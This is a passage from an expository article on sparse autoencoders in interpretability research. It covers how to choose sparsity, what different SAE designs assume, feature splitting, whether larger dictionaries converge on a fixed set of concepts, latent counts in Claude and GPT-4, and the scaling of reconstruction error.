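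The estimate is uncertain. The score had a clear minimum in some cases but was almost flat above K = 200 in others. The toy data had no superposition, and the experiments covered only a few layers of two small models. The first-letter tests in *A is for Absorption* also gave different results, with the cleanest latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in early layers and 50 to 100 in later ones. Those tests used different SAEs and a single family of concepts, so the two results may be compatible, but they don't establish a single correct K.

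There may not be a single correct K even for one layer. At K = 750, most projections in Gemma-2-2B were even closer to zero than at K = 200, but a separate group had very large values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that K was then too high for some latents and still too low for others. If so, SAEs that learn a separate threshold for each latent should do better. At high K, they did predict labelled properties much better than SAEs with one shared limit.

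When the right K is uncertain, starting high seems safer. In the toy data, an SAE that began training at K = 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct atoms, but one that began at 2 and moved up to 11 never fully recovered.

### What each type of SAE assumes

The rule that makes a code sparse, such as JumpReLU's separate threshold for each latent, also limits which concepts an SAE can separate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits from the region of activation space where each type of latent can be active. It also introduces an alternative design called SpaDE.

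| Type of SAE | Where a latent is active | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others |
| Top-K | Where its reading is among the K largest | Concepts lie at different angles, and all need the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Concepts occupy different regions, which may vary in shape and number of dimensions |

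Suppose the vectors for small, medium and large towns lie in three clusters along a line through the origin. A flat boundary can separate the small towns or the large ones from the rest, but not the medium ones. Angles can't distinguish the clusters either if all three lie in the same direction from the origin. A latent that is active near a particular point could pick out the medium towns.

Another problem with a top-K rule is that it allows the same number of latents for every input. Some concepts may need only one dimension and others several, so a fixed K would be too high for the simple ones or too low for the complicated ones. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can use more latents for some inputs than for others.

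The experiments in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, match these predictions. On artificial clusters in two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a concept poorly if no straight line could separate it from the others. When clusters had different numbers of dimensions, top-K SAEs had large errors for concepts with more than K dimensions. SpaDE did well in both cases. Its latents also matched known categories more closely than those of the other SAEs in a small language model trained on formal languages and in a vision model given images from ten classes.

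However, SpaDE also assumes that concepts share a fixed total. It calculates their amounts from the distances between the activation vector and a set of learned points, and it forces those amounts to add up to 1. The reconstruction is thus a weighted average of atoms, so a larger amount of one concept leaves less for the others. This suits data in which each item belongs to one category, but it fits less well for a headline that is fully about tennis and also fully about England.

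## Whether larger dictionaries settle on a fixed set

If a layer represents a fixed list of M concepts, SAEs with more latents should recover more of them and keep those that smaller SAEs found. Once an SAE has recovered all M, adding latents should reveal no new concepts. Researchers can test this by training SAEs of many sizes on the same activations and comparing their latents.

### Feature splitting

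In 2023, Bricken and colleagues made an early comparison of SAEs of different sizes. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of encoding arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one for digits in base64 text, one for letters and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had still more. Similarly, a smaller SAE had one latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while a larger one had several for "the" in particular branches of mathematics. This replacement of a broad latent by narrower ones is called feature splitting.

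Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning would return an idealized set of features if the dictionary were unlimited in size. On this view, the network stores related features along very similar directions, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with a single latent. Splitting these latents brings the dictionary closer to the true features, and it should stop when every true feature has its own latent.

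Others suspect that the narrow latents are composites that a sparsity penalty favours, such as an atom for "the" combined with an atom for algebra. In that case, splitting moves the dictionary further from the true atoms.

Both explanations predict that the narrow latents have similar directions, either because they are neighbours in a cluster or because they share a component. Similarity alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

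### Moving latents between SAEs

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAE latents are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" introduced SAE stitching to test completeness. The method inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If a latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the error falls. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the error rises, because the reconstruction now includes it twice.

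Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7, called novel latents, tended to reduce the error when added to the smaller SAE. The others, called reconstruction latents, had to replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

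The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. Leask and colleagues could turn the 768-latent SAE step by step into one with 12,288 latents by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of similar ones.

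Novel latents show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, but they would also appear if there were a fixed list of 100,000 concepts, since 768 latents can't cover that many. The error was still falling at the largest size, which is more telling. The first doubling of the dictionary lowered it by 18% and the last by 6%, from 1.21 to 1.14, with about the same number of active latents. The gains were shrinking, but the dictionary wasn't yet complete at 98,304 latents.

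### Latents made of other latents

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as would be expected if they were composites. To investigate, Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE, which learns to reconstruct the atoms of another SAE rather than activation vectors. It represents each atom as a sparse sum of more basic directions. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a post, also describes the method.

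A meta-SAE trained on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE learned 2,304 directions, called meta-latents, and used about four to describe each atom. It described the atom for Albert Einstein with meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It described the atom for the Android operating system with meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

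To test whether such descriptions were informative, Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the explanations of an atom's meta-latents and asked which of five SAE latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent with its closest match from that SAE made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate.

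This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs have interpretable parts, but weaker evidence that those latents aren't atoms. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists could be in the remaining 45%. A network might also give "Einstein" its own direction and place it close to "scientist" because the two are related, and the meta-SAE would then still find a "scientist" component in it. As in the example of the elephant and its attributes, a direction can have parts and still play its own role in the network.

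### Different random seeds

A fixed set of concepts also shouldn't depend on chance. SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared SAEs for a layer of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seeds. SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their features.

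Pairs of small SAEs have a much larger share of latents in common than pairs of large ones. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in their GPT-2 SAEs had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Peng and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on a Google model and matched each latent to at most one latent in the other SAE. They matched 91.8% of the latents at a dictionary size of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768.

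The share of matching latents fell as the SAEs grew, but the number of matches rose from 470 to 3,564 and then 17,856. In the Llama SAEs, a 30% share would be about 39,000 matching latents. The models and methods differ, so these figures don't form a single series, but they suggest that larger SAEs share more latents across seeds while also learning many that depend on the seed.

Two SAEs could disagree even if there is a fixed set, because they could each recover it imperfectly in different ways. On artificial data with known concepts, training missed some of the concepts even though the true dictionary fitted the data perfectly.

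### What an L1 penalty does without a size limit

Even perfect training might not lead to a fixed set, because the best dictionary under an L1 penalty can keep growing. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) finds that when the number of latents is unlimited, splitting continues until every ray of data has its own atom. A ray is a half-line starting at the constant vector b, so all the activation vectors on it differ from b in the same direction.

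Representing a vector with one atom that points in its direction incurs a lower sparsity penalty than combining two atoms with different directions. With enough atoms, an optimal dictionary can therefore use a single atom for each vector, and vectors that point in the same direction can share one.

The number of atoms needed then depends on λ, b and the number of rays. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the amounts, vectors within λ/2 of b need no atom, because using one would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. As λ approaches zero, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm.

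This dictionary stopped growing because the data lay on four rays. A real network's activations are unlikely to be so simple. Even red circles would lie on infinitely many rays if the strengths of "red" and "circle" varied independently. The dictionary would then keep gaining atoms as data was added, until it became a list of individual items.

No real SAE has come near the limit this result describes. Training sets contain millions or billions of vectors, while the SAEs in this section have at most about 131,000 latents. The result also reflects the L1 penalty rather than a property of the network. Even if the same vectors were sums of a few true atoms, the penalty would still be lowest with one atom per ray.

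Dorrell also derived a rule that applies to dictionaries of ordinary size. In an optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty, the inputs that activate one latent can't all activate another. A "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent therefore can't both be active on every labrador, so the SAE has to split the broad concept or have a "dog" latent that misses some labradors. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 SAE and found none that violated the condition behind this rule on text like the SAE's training data. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

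### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues replied in October 2026 with a theory in which a fixed set of atoms exists even though SAEs vary. They argue that SAEs are too small to contain every atom, so each SAE recovers the most common ones. As an SAE grows, it should keep those atoms and add rarer ones. Their Theorem 2, the "recovery principle", gives conditions under which this happens.

Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which atom i is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. The tail mass T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all atoms after the first m. It is also the average number of active atoms per input that a dictionary of the m most common atoms would miss. According to the theorem, a dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

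pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that depends on neither m nor M. An atom must therefore be more common, by some factor, than all the atoms beyond the first m put together.

A true atom is recovered if some learned atom has a cosine similarity with it above a chosen threshold and some latent is active on nearly the same inputs as it, as measured by the F1 score. This score is 1 if the latent is active on every input with the concept and on no others, and it falls with every miss or false alarm.

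The theorem assumes that each activation vector is exactly a sum of K true atoms, as in the uniqueness theorem, and makes these further assumptions:

- Whenever one atom is active, each of the others is absent with at least some fixed probability.
- The amounts of the active atoms vary freely, so that no range of combinations is missing or overwhelmingly common.
- The learned dictionary uses the true K and meets the isometry condition.
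- Its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible error for its size.

The proof turns a limit on the error into a limit on the directions:

1. A dictionary of the m most common true atoms has an average squared error of at most K × T(m). The learned dictionary's error is therefore at most a constant times that.
2. If atom i is common enough compared with this error, the learned dictionary must accurately reconstruct the vectors from enough different sets of K atoms that include atom i.
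3. For each such set, some K learned atoms must span nearly the same space as the K true ones.
4. The spaces for all these sets have only the line of atom i in common. One learned atom must therefore lie close to that line.

The third step is the hardest, because many groups of learned atoms could each cover a small piece of the same space. The isometry condition prevents this by forcing nearby vectors to have similar codes. It follows that there is a region in which the dictionary uses a single group of atoms.

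### How many atoms the theorem guarantees

The strength of the guarantee depends on how quickly concepts become rare. Suppose pᵢ is proportional to i^(−α), so that a larger α means a steeper fall. For α above 1, the tail mass is roughly proportional to m^(1−α). Atom i then meets the condition as long as i^(−α) is at least some constant times m^(1−α), which is true up to a rank of the order of

m^(1−1/α).

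For m = 131,072 and α = 2, this is about 362 atoms, or 0.3% of the dictionary. For α = 1.5 it is about 51, and for α = 1.1 only about 3. Doubling the dictionary from 65,536 latents raises the figure for α = 2 from 256 to 362. The frequencies of English words roughly follow α = 1, where the number of atoms no longer grows with m. If concepts are distributed like words, the theorem guarantees very few atoms.

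These figures also leave out the constants. With K = 8 and γ = 0.5 in the isometry condition, the formulas in the proof make C larger than 10²⁰⁰. No atom can be active on more than 100% of inputs, so the theorem guarantees something only if the tail mass is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. The theorem as proved therefore guarantees nothing at any practical size, unless the dictionary is already large enough to hold essentially every atom. A better proof might lower C a great deal, but for now the theorem is a reason to expect a certain pattern, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

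Peng and colleagues report that, in simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the bound guarantees. They created artificial 512-dimensional vectors from 4,096 known atoms, with eight active at a time, and trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. With α = 1.6 and the correct K, about 94% to 96% of the latents in each smaller SAE had a match with similar activity in every larger one. At size 2,048, that is more than 1,900 latents, while the formula without constants gives about 17 atoms. Setting K much too low made activity patterns less consistent across sizes.

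### Broad and narrow concepts together

Theorem 2 doesn't cover concepts where one implies another, because it requires that, for every pair of atoms, each sometimes appears without the other. Theorem 3 extends it to families of three atoms, a parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. The condition has the same form as in Theorem 2, but the tail mass is computed over families, and the dictionary has room for only m/3 of them. If a family is common enough, the parent and both children each get a latent that is active on the right inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the directions, which the data can't fully determine when a child never appears without its parent.

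Peng and colleagues use this to explain feature splitting. Take a family in which "pet" is the parent and "dog" and "cat" are the children:

- With one latent for the family, the SAE learns a mixture of all three directions, which is active on every pet.
- With two latents, the best choice is "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", and no latent responds to every pet.
- With three latents, "pet", "dog" and "cat" can each have their own.

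A broad latent should therefore disappear as the SAE grows and return when the SAE is larger still. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale feature splitting, because it happens at intermediate sizes. They call a mixture such as "pet + dog" a molecule, because it consists of several atoms. A low K has an effect similar to that of a small dictionary, because using a single "pet + dog" latent leaves room in the code for another concept.

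### Latents that persist as SAEs grow

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines and similar tools can compare with the vectors of other texts. The researchers collected vectors for about 90 million texts and trained top-K SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. K rose with size, from 32 for the smallest SAEs to 128 for the two largest.

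Their first prediction was that many latents in a small SAE would have a match in every larger one. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one partner per comparison. Of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% had a match in all five larger SAEs for the Google model, and 69.4% did for the Nvidia model. When they instead matched latents whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.7, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

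For the Google model, they also measured how much the result depended on the seed and on K:

| Size of SAE | Matched in an SAE of the same size with another seed | Persisted in all larger SAEs | Persisted when the smaller SAE had K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At size 32,768, nearly as many latents had a match in both larger SAEs as had a match in another SAE of the same size, so most of the mismatch at this size probably comes from differences between training runs rather than from the larger dictionaries. At size 512, SAEs trained from different seeds learned almost the same latents, but about 40% of the latents were missing from at least one larger SAE. This would happen if those latents were mixtures, which a small dictionary can learn reliably and a larger one can break up.

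A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a lenient threshold for matching latents. An equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a similarity of about 0.71 with each, so a "red circle" latent could count as a match for "red". The results based on activity are more convincing, because a latent for red circles does not activate on red squares. Fewer latents persist by this measure, but still more than half of those at size 4,096.

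Persistent latents also tended to be more common, as the theory predicts. For SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. However, many other theories would predict this too, because rare concepts provide less training data and so should be harder to learn consistently.

### Latents shared across different data

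The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts would share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues divided their datasets twice, once by whether they used Wikipedia and once at random. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on each part and on the full collection. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of SAEs.

The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched across datasets, and the median was 1%. This suggests that the SAEs agreed for reasons other than the general similarity of the data. But principal component analysis is a weak baseline here, because when data vary about equally along several directions, small changes in the data can produce quite different components.

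In the seed experiments, training twice on the same data gave 87.0% agreement at size 4,096 and 54.5% at size 32,768, so some of the disagreement across datasets would probably have occurred even with identical data. Latents that were common in both datasets were again much more likely to match.

If the data determines the set of concepts, different networks should share that set too. Peng and colleagues compared the activity of latents in the largest SAEs for the two embedding models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (8%) matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 matched at 0.5 or higher. The shared latents included one for trade tariffs and one for trigonometric half-angle identities. Chance would produce far fewer matches, but most latents had no close counterpart in the other model.

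### Parents that return

To test the third prediction, Peng and colleagues used hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each label, they chose the latent and threshold with the best F1 score on half of the data and tested that choice on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest SAEs. Overall, then, the gains in larger SAEs were not limited to narrow labels.

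As predicted, the general latent for words that begin with "a" disappeared in a larger dictionary and returned in an even larger one. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent detected at least 88% of the test words in each of the groups starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" detected only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words, and each of those groups had its own latent. With 131,072 latents, one latent again detected at least 93% of each group, and the narrower latents remained.

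But K was 32 in the first two of these SAEs and 128 in the last. When Peng and colleagues used K = 128 at every size they retested, the effect disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from setting K too low. The experiment therefore shows that broad and narrow latents can coexist, as Theorem 3 predicts, but not that enlarging the dictionary alone restores a lost parent.

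A search of the largest Google-model SAE for broad latents that were usually active whenever a narrower one was found 114,762 such pairs. One chain leads from food to potatoes to hash browns. The search required the broad latent to be active on roughly 70% or more of the inputs that activated the narrower one, so some of these broad latents could still have the gaps that absorption causes.

All these results come from models that produce one vector per text. Chat models produce a vector for every token and use it to choose the next token, so their activations also contain information about position, grammar and upcoming words. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual streams of language models.

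### A count that levels off

Another approach is to count how many latents an SAE effectively uses and see whether the count stops rising. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the total activity over many inputs. Their effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% give an F of about 3.4. In toy models of superposition, where the true value is known, F had a correlation of 0.94 with that value. Bereska and colleagues also report that F converges as the dictionary grows, provided that it is trained with appropriate regularization (here an L1 penalty).

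Dorrell's analysis suggests why the penalty would matter. A stronger penalty leaves more of the data without an atom and allows larger errors elsewhere, so adding latents stops being worthwhile sooner. If this is the reason, the level at which F settles depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

The measure also gives little weight to rare latents. If 1,000 latents share all the activity equally, F is 1,000. If a million rare latents are added and together account for 1% of the activity, F rises only to about 1,130. A stable F therefore suggests that the heavily used latents have stopped splitting, but the number of rare ones could still be growing.

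### How the opposing results can both be true

The results for and against a fixed set come from SAEs with different sparsity rules. On a finite dataset, a dictionary of true atoms and a dictionary with one atom per data point can both have zero error. An L1 penalty favours one atom per data point because it rewards using fewer atoms to reconstruct each point. For the same reason, it favours a single "pet + dog" atom over separate atoms for "pet" and "dog". A top-K rule doesn't reward using fewer atoms, as long as the SAE has enough latents and a large enough K.

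Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty, and their SAEs had between 35 and 44 active latents on average. If that is too few, Peng and colleagues' theory predicts the composite latents that Leask and colleagues found. Applying meta-SAEs to large top-K SAEs with a higher K would help test this. If the latents still divided into a few interpretable parts, the L1 penalty and too few active latents could not fully explain the composites.

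Leask and colleagues described the latents of a large SAE as sums of directions like those in a small one, while Peng and colleagues described the latents of small SAEs as sums of latents from their largest SAE. For example, a latent in an SAE of size 4,096 responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, and the largest SAE had separate latents for these. Reconstructing the mixed latent to within a squared error of 5% took 17 of the largest SAE's latents. Since either kind of latent can be expressed at least partly in terms of the other, such a description can't by itself show which ones are the atoms.

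A stable core also doesn't show that the list is finite. The constant in the recovery principle doesn't depend on M, so common latents should persist in the same way whether the full list has a million atoms or a billion. If concepts become rare quickly enough, the tail mass stays small however long the list is. The tests therefore support a set of common concepts that larger SAEs keep, but they can't show whether the number of rare concepts is finite.

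## How many concepts have been found in real models

Nobody has a complete count of the concepts in any language model. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary in advance, so the number of latents partly reflects how much computing power they were willing to use. The SAEs that Anthropic and OpenAI trained in 2024 on single layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 had roughly 12 million and 15 million latents in use, respectively. Even so, the Claude SAE had no latents for some things the model had clearly learned.

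### An early estimate for a tiny model

In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried to estimate the true number of concepts in one layer of a language model (*Minor sparse coding update*). The model had six layers and a residual stream with only 16 dimensions, and they studied the 64 neurons of its third MLP block.

They trained many SAEs with different sizes and L1 penalties, both on the model's activations and on artificial data with 512 known features. On the artificial data, they could check which SAEs had recovered the true features. They also measured two quantities that don't require knowing the true features: how many latents never activate, and how closely a dictionary's atoms match those of larger dictionaries. Both quantities varied with dictionary size in similar ways on the real and artificial data. From this they concluded, very tentatively, that the layer had between 512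 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. After labelling some of the features, they estimated that about 600 were easy to describe.

In a random sample of 31 latents, one responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", one to Greek letters and one to decimal points in inequalities. The researchers marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, and some of the others also responded to unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". A replication post, *Conjecture's sparse coding in small transformers*, also recovered many more features than dimensions, using models with 32 residual dimensions.

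Unlike most later work, this was an attempt to estimate M itself. But a model this small can represent only a fraction of the concepts in its training text, so the estimate reflects the model's capacity more than the data.

### Millions of latents in Claude and GPT-4

The first very large dictionaries came in 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE on a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Both groups called a latent dead if it never activated in 10 million tokens.

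| Model | Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The GPT-4 result suggests that the rising share of dead latents in the Claude SAEs came from the training method rather than from the layer running out of concepts. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in OpenAI's tests. Gao and colleagues avoided most of this by starting each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its atom, and by training the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. The test for dead latents can also miscount latents for rare concepts. A latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would have only a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million, so it would almost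 always count as dead.

The Claude SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 active latents per token on average. To measure how much it matters what an SAE misses, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstructions. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A more common measure compares the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting all the activations to zero, and it gives a much higher score of 98.2%. Gao and colleagues point out that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

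Templeton and colleagues asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well passages matched the description of the latent they activated. For four latents chosen because they were easy to interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, passages that strongly activated the latent matched its description well, while weaker activations were less specific. In an automated interpretability test, 100 random latents scored significantly higher on average than 100 random neurons. To test whether a latent affects the model's behavior, the researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed activity, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They had more trouble measuring whether a latent responds to every instance of its concept, a test that would reveal feature absorption.

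Gao and colleagues checked whether single latents could predict the labels in 61 classification datasets, and whether short patterns of tokens could explain when a latent activates. They warned that an explanation can score well while being far too broad, as "stop" did for a latent that activates only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". By their own account, many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough, so the 15 million live latents can't be counted as 15 million concepts.

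### Adding up smaller dictionaries

More recent work has produced large totals by training many smaller SAEs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the two smaller models, SAEs were trained at three places in every layer: the residual stream, the output of the MLP block and the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens. The smallest model has 28 layers, and each place in each layer has one dictionary of about 16,000 latents and one of about 65,000, for a total of about 6.9 million latents. The largest of these dictionaries is about 1/500 the size of Anthropic's.

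Such totals can count one concept many times. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so the concept "is in Arabic script" could have a latent in dozens of dictionaries. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses 425,984 latents for a Gemma model, 16,384 in each of 26 layers. If every layer represented the same concepts, there would be only 16,384 distinct concepts.

He and colleagues also found that, for attention outputs, SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000 at the same K. They suggest that feature splitting and absorption had broken stable features into less consistent pieces. In a case study, they looked for latents that were active on refusals and used them to make the models refuse requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This is evidence that selected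 latents affect behaviour, but it can't show that millions of latents are interpretable.

### Why rare concepts set the number

Templeton and colleagues tested which known concepts had their own latent. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase for each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of each latent from the passages that activated it. A person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept or part of it.

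Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a corresponding latent, even in the SAE with 34 million latents. Larger SAEs added detail. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

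To see what decides whether a concept gets a latent, the researchers took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurred in text resembling the training data. Names that occurred often almost always had a latent and very rare ones usually did not. The threshold was similar for all four categories and fell as the dictionary grew. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below

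1 / (number of live latents).

For the largest SAE, with 12 million live latents, this is roughly 80 occurrences per billion tokens. For the smallest it is nearly 1,000.

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should get its own latent when the dictionary has about a billion live latents, more than 80 times as many as the largest Claude SAE. If 65% of latents were dead, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion in total. The training data must also contain the concept often enough for the SAE to learn it. If that took 1,000 occurrences, training would need a trillion tokens. The 40 billion tokens OpenAI used would contain only about 40 occurrences.

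Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common concept has a frequency of roughly c/i for some constant c. A dictionary of the n most common concepts includes concepts with frequencies down to c/n, which matches the observed threshold if c is a little below 1. The number of latents needed depends heavily on how quickly frequencies fall. If they fell as 1/i², a dictionary of about 32,000 latents would include concepts that occur once in a billion tokens.

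Under Zipf's law, the recovery principle guarantees the recovery of very few atoms. The Claude SAEs still added concepts roughly in order of frequency, as the principle predicts.

The frequency counts are imprecise. A search for the element "lead" also finds the verb, for example, and the experiment can't separate frequency in the SAE's training data from frequency in Claude's. More importantly, a combination of latents can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similar combinations might identify the boroughs that lack their own latents, so the 60% figure doesn't show that the dictionary fails to distinguish them.

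Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet contains, and they questioned whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it. They thought they were quite likely still orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training the model did.

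Like counts of different words, these results can't show whether the list of concepts is fixed but very long or keeps growing. At its limit, the rule gives one atom per data point, because a dictionary that includes every concept occurring just once in N tokens would need about N live latents.

### An error that levels off

Another approach is to measure how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow. If the data are exact sums of at most K atoms from a list of M, the error should reach zero once the dictionary contains all M, provided that training finds them. Gao and colleagues trained top-K SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted this formula to the results:

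error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln K ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

The error is the fraction of the variance that the SAE fails to explain. The part that depends on m shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the other exponential depends only on K. With K = 128, the formula simplifies to

error ≈ 2.14 × m^(−0.22) + 0.18.

| Latents (m) | Part that shrinks with size | Constant part | Total error |
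|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The last two rows are extrapolations well beyond any SAE the group trained. Halving the shrinking part takes about 23 times as many latents. Doubling K, the number of active latents, lowers the constant part by only about 6%. The formula applies only when K is far below d.

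The shrinking part is consistent with a long tail of rare concepts that larger dictionaries gradually add, but it doesn't show where the tail might end. Larger language models in the GPT-4 family also needed more latents to reach the same error at the same K, so M seems to depend on the network as well as the data.

If the fit is right, adding more concepts to the list would never remove the constant part, so at least one of the other assumptions must be failing. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or unstructured noise. K could also be too low, or the encoder could be choosing poor codes. Curved feature manifolds could distort the scaling as well.

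However, the formula can't hold at every size, because a dictionary with one atom per vector has no error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a dictionary would be so large that the constant may still be a good description of any dictionary someone could train.

### What the unexplained part contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well a linear function of an activation vector x could predict the SAE's error, which is x minus the SAE's reconstruction of x. They fitted this function on 150,000 activation vectors and tested it on another 97,000, using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

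Suppose an SAE has no atom for "chess", and the chess direction is perpendicular to all the others. When a text is about chess, the error is the chess direction multiplied by how strongly it is present in the activation x. Projecting x onto the chess direction gives this error, so a linear function of x can predict it. Errors caused by the SAE's own thresholds, such as when a latent wrongly stays inactive, are generally not linear functions of x.

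About half of the error was linearly predictable, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues take this to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. The size of the error was easier to predict, with linear functions explaining 70% to 95% of its variation. Large SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

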